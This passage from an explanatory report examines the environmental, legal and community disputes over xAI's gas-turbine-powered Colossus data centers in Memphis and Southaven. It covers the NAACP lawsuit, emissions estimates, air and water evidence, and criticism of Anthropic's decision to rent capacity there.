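xAI repeated the approach on a larger scale for Colossus 2. Between August and December 2025, it installed 27 turbines on Stanton Road in Southaven, just across the state line. They could generate 495 megawatts. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice, another nonprofit law firm, also represents the NAACP.

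Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no permit, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. On 14 April 2026, the NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI, by then part of SpaceX, and its subsidiary MZX Tech. They asked a federal court to stop the turbines until they had permits, order the best available pollution controls and impose penalties.

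On 6 May, the day Anthropic announced its deal, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to shut down the turbines while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reports the NAACP's argument that machines more than 100 feet long and weighing 200,000 pounds are not "mobile". The number of turbines had grown since the lawsuit. Southern Environmental Law Center's *NAACP asks court for emergency action to stop illegal air pollution* (2026) gives the number as 33, and International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* reports that later court filings showed 57.

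The alleged pollution grew with the plant. These are again potential emissions, in tons a year, and the last row probably refers to the 57 turbines:

| Turbines | NOx | Fine particles | Carbon monoxide | Formaldehyde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27, April 2026 | 1,700 | 180 | 500 | 19 |
| 33, May | 2,507 | 236 | 837 | 25 |
| Later total | Over 5,000 | Not given | Not given | 47 |

Tom's Hardware gives the later total in *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* and claims in the headline that the plant "emits" these amounts. The plant could emit that much if every turbine ran at full power all year, which is unlikely because some are spares.

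### SpaceX's defense and the government's help

SpaceX's main defense is that it followed the regulator's instructions. Mississippi supports the company, arguing that the lawsuit threatens the state's ability to regulate its own environment, according to Hardiman in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*.

On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and end it. DiGangi's *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security. Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned the court in August that without the plant Grok "would largely cease to function" and other AI services would suffer.

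Those other services probably include Claude, since Anthropic rents chips at Colossus 2. SpaceX's rental of Colossus 1 to Anthropic also weakens its argument a little. Colossus 1 is large and doesn't depend on Southaven, but SpaceX can't easily move Grok there because it has rented out the whole data center.

On 19 October, Judge Debra M. Brown rejected the government's attempt to end the lawsuit. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that she ruled the head of the EPA could take part in the case but could not end it alone. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters when regulators don't act, and that right would mean little if the government could cancel any such lawsuit.

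On 30 October she also refused SpaceX's own request to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she ruled the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but didn't consider the court bound by it. She also rejected an argument that citizen lawsuits are unconstitutional.

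The judge hasn't found SpaceX liable. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the case could succeed if the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true. But few people dispute the main facts, that the turbines are there and have no permits, so the ruling removes much of SpaceX's defense. The regulator's assurance could still matter when she decides on penalties.

The injunction seems to have been undecided in early November. The court had planned a hearing for 24 August and postponed it.

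### What SpaceX and Anthropic could lose in court

The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted the whole plant as one violation, that would be about $45 million a year, slightly more than one day of Anthropic's rent under the June terms. If it counted 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be $1.2 billion a year, or about a month's rent, which SpaceX could also afford.

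An injunction would do much more harm because it could cut off a large part of the power for Colossus 2, and Anthropic has no public guarantee that SpaceX would prioritize power for Claude's chips over Grok's.

That risk should shrink during 2027. In March 2026 Mississippi granted a permit for a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines. Our Tupelo, a local news site, reports that the plant is expected early next year, citing court documents. SpaceX has agreed with the state to remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027, just under two years after the first ones arrived. That would meet the 24-month limit in the new EPA rule. It would exceed the 12-month limit on which the Mississippi regulator based its exemption, unless the remaining turbines are ones SpaceX brought in later.

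The opponents are also fighting the permanent permit. In their April appeal, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) complained that the state had relied largely on xAI's own modeling of the pollution. LaTricea Adams, who leads Young, Gifted & Green, objected that Memphis residents breathe the same air but had no say in Mississippi's decision.

### Measurements and health effects

The emissions tonnages in the lawsuits are only the starting point for estimating how many people a power plant makes ill. Researchers first model how wind and weather spread the pollution, then estimate how much of it people in each neighborhood breathe. Finally, they apply results from large medical studies to predict extra cases of asthma, heart disease or early death. Each step adds uncertainty to the estimate.

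The available measurements of the air around Colossus 1 point in different directions:

- **Ozone monitors:** Four of the five official monitors in the Memphis area exceeded the federal limit in mid-2025, while all five had met it three years earlier, according to the opponents' petition to EPA.
- **City samples:** In June 2025 the City of Memphis had a laboratory test the air at three places, including Boxtown. It reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it tested.
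- **Satellite data:** Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, had risen 79% right around the data center since xAI arrived.

The ozone readings show that the area already had bad air, but not that xAI caused it. Regulators judge ozone by a three-year average, and the turbines started only in June 2024. Ozone also takes hours to form, so the worst effects of a plant's NOx can appear many miles downwind.

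The city's tests are weak evidence that the turbines were harmless. They covered only a couple of days, when the wind may have carried the exhaust elsewhere, and they left out ozone, the pollutant that most worried opponents. But they are evidence against the idea that people in Boxtown were constantly breathing dangerous concentrations of the pollutants measured.

The satellite result suggests that the turbines had a local effect. But a satellite measures the gas in the whole column of air below it, not just at ground level, and peak levels usually rise much more than the average. Trucks and other factories also emit the gas.

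xAI has cited a finding by the health department that its project "does not contribute to an exceedance" of national air standards, the Memphis Flyer reported. That finding came with the application for the 15 cleaner turbines, so it can't settle what the earlier ones did.

On this evidence, xAI probably added noticeably to the pollution in an area that already had too much. Doctors have good evidence that NOx, ozone and fine particles worsen asthma and heart disease, so the added pollution probably did some harm. None of these measurements can show whether the harm was a few extra asthma attacks or something much worse. The lack of good independent measurements is a bigger problem in Southaven, where the potential emissions are larger and homes are close by.

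### Water and the delayed recycling plant

Colossus 1 also uses a lot of drinking water for cooling. Memphis takes its water from the Memphis Sand aquifer, a deep layer of sand that holds very clean groundwater. A local group, Protect Our Aquifer, put the site's use at 1.3 million gallons a day and expected it to approach 5 million.

A physical calculation gives a similar range. If cooling towers removed all the heat from 340 megawatts of computers by evaporating water, they would use about 3.2 million gallons a day.

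xAI promised an $80 million plant that would clean wastewater for use in the towers, and broke ground on it in August 2025. Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) covers the project under the name Colossus Water Recycling Plant. Musk later put it on hold until Colossus 2 was complete, and the mayor and the head of the utility publicly urged the company to finish it. When Anthropic moved in, the data center was still using drinking water, according to Wittenberg (2026), in *Anthropic moves into Musk’s Memphis data center*.

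### Taxes and jobs

Supporters point mainly to investment and tax revenue. The Memphis City Council voted in 2025 to reserve a quarter of xAI's city property taxes for neighborhoods within five miles of its sites, so Boxtown should get some of the money. In Mississippi, Governor Tate Reeves has written that xAI's $20 billion investment there will create thousands of jobs.

The tax argument is stronger than the jobs argument. A data center contains billions of dollars of taxable equipment but needs few people once it is running, so most of the thousands of jobs will probably be in construction. Justin Pearson, who represents part of Memphis in the state legislature, said, "The amount of tax money is not worth our lives."

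MLK50 reported that the audience at the December hearing was divided between supporters and opponents of xAI. But at the February hearing in Southaven on the permanent turbines, no speaker supported the plan.

### Criticism of Anthropic and its electricity pledge

On the day of the deal, Wittenberg wrote that Colossus 1 had already "repeatedly come under fire" for its environmental effects and had attracted a congressional investigation. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible AI company, which makes its choice of site easy to criticize.

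Anthropic has a fairly good defense for renting Colossus 1. xAI had removed the unpermitted turbines months earlier, the remaining ones have strict controls, and SpaceX would probably have found another use for the chips if Anthropic had refused them. That defense doesn't work for Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to rent capacity there in May, weeks after the NAACP sued over the turbines that power it, and later rented more. Its rent also helps SpaceX pay for further expansion.

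Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to the criticism of the turbines. In February 2026 it made a separate pledge to cover increases in consumer electricity prices that its data centers cause, and to pay for the grid upgrades they need.

A large data center can raise other customers' bills in two ways. The utility may charge all customers for new lines and substations, or the extra demand may force it to buy more expensive power. Anthropic's pledge addresses both. This could matter in Memphis, where 300 megawatts is roughly 7% to 10% of the city's peak demand.

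But it is unclear whether the pledge covers Colossus. Anthropic made its commitments for data centers it develops with partners. For capacity it leases in existing buildings, it said only that it was exploring ways to deal with the effect on prices. Even if the pledge applied, Anthropic could argue that it caused no increase, because xAI was drawing power there before the deal.

The pledge also does not address air pollution or water. A turbine beside the data center can help keep household bills down because it reduces the power the site takes from the grid. A family in Southaven could pay no more for electricity, as Anthropic promised, and still live half a mile from dozens of turbines that lack permits.
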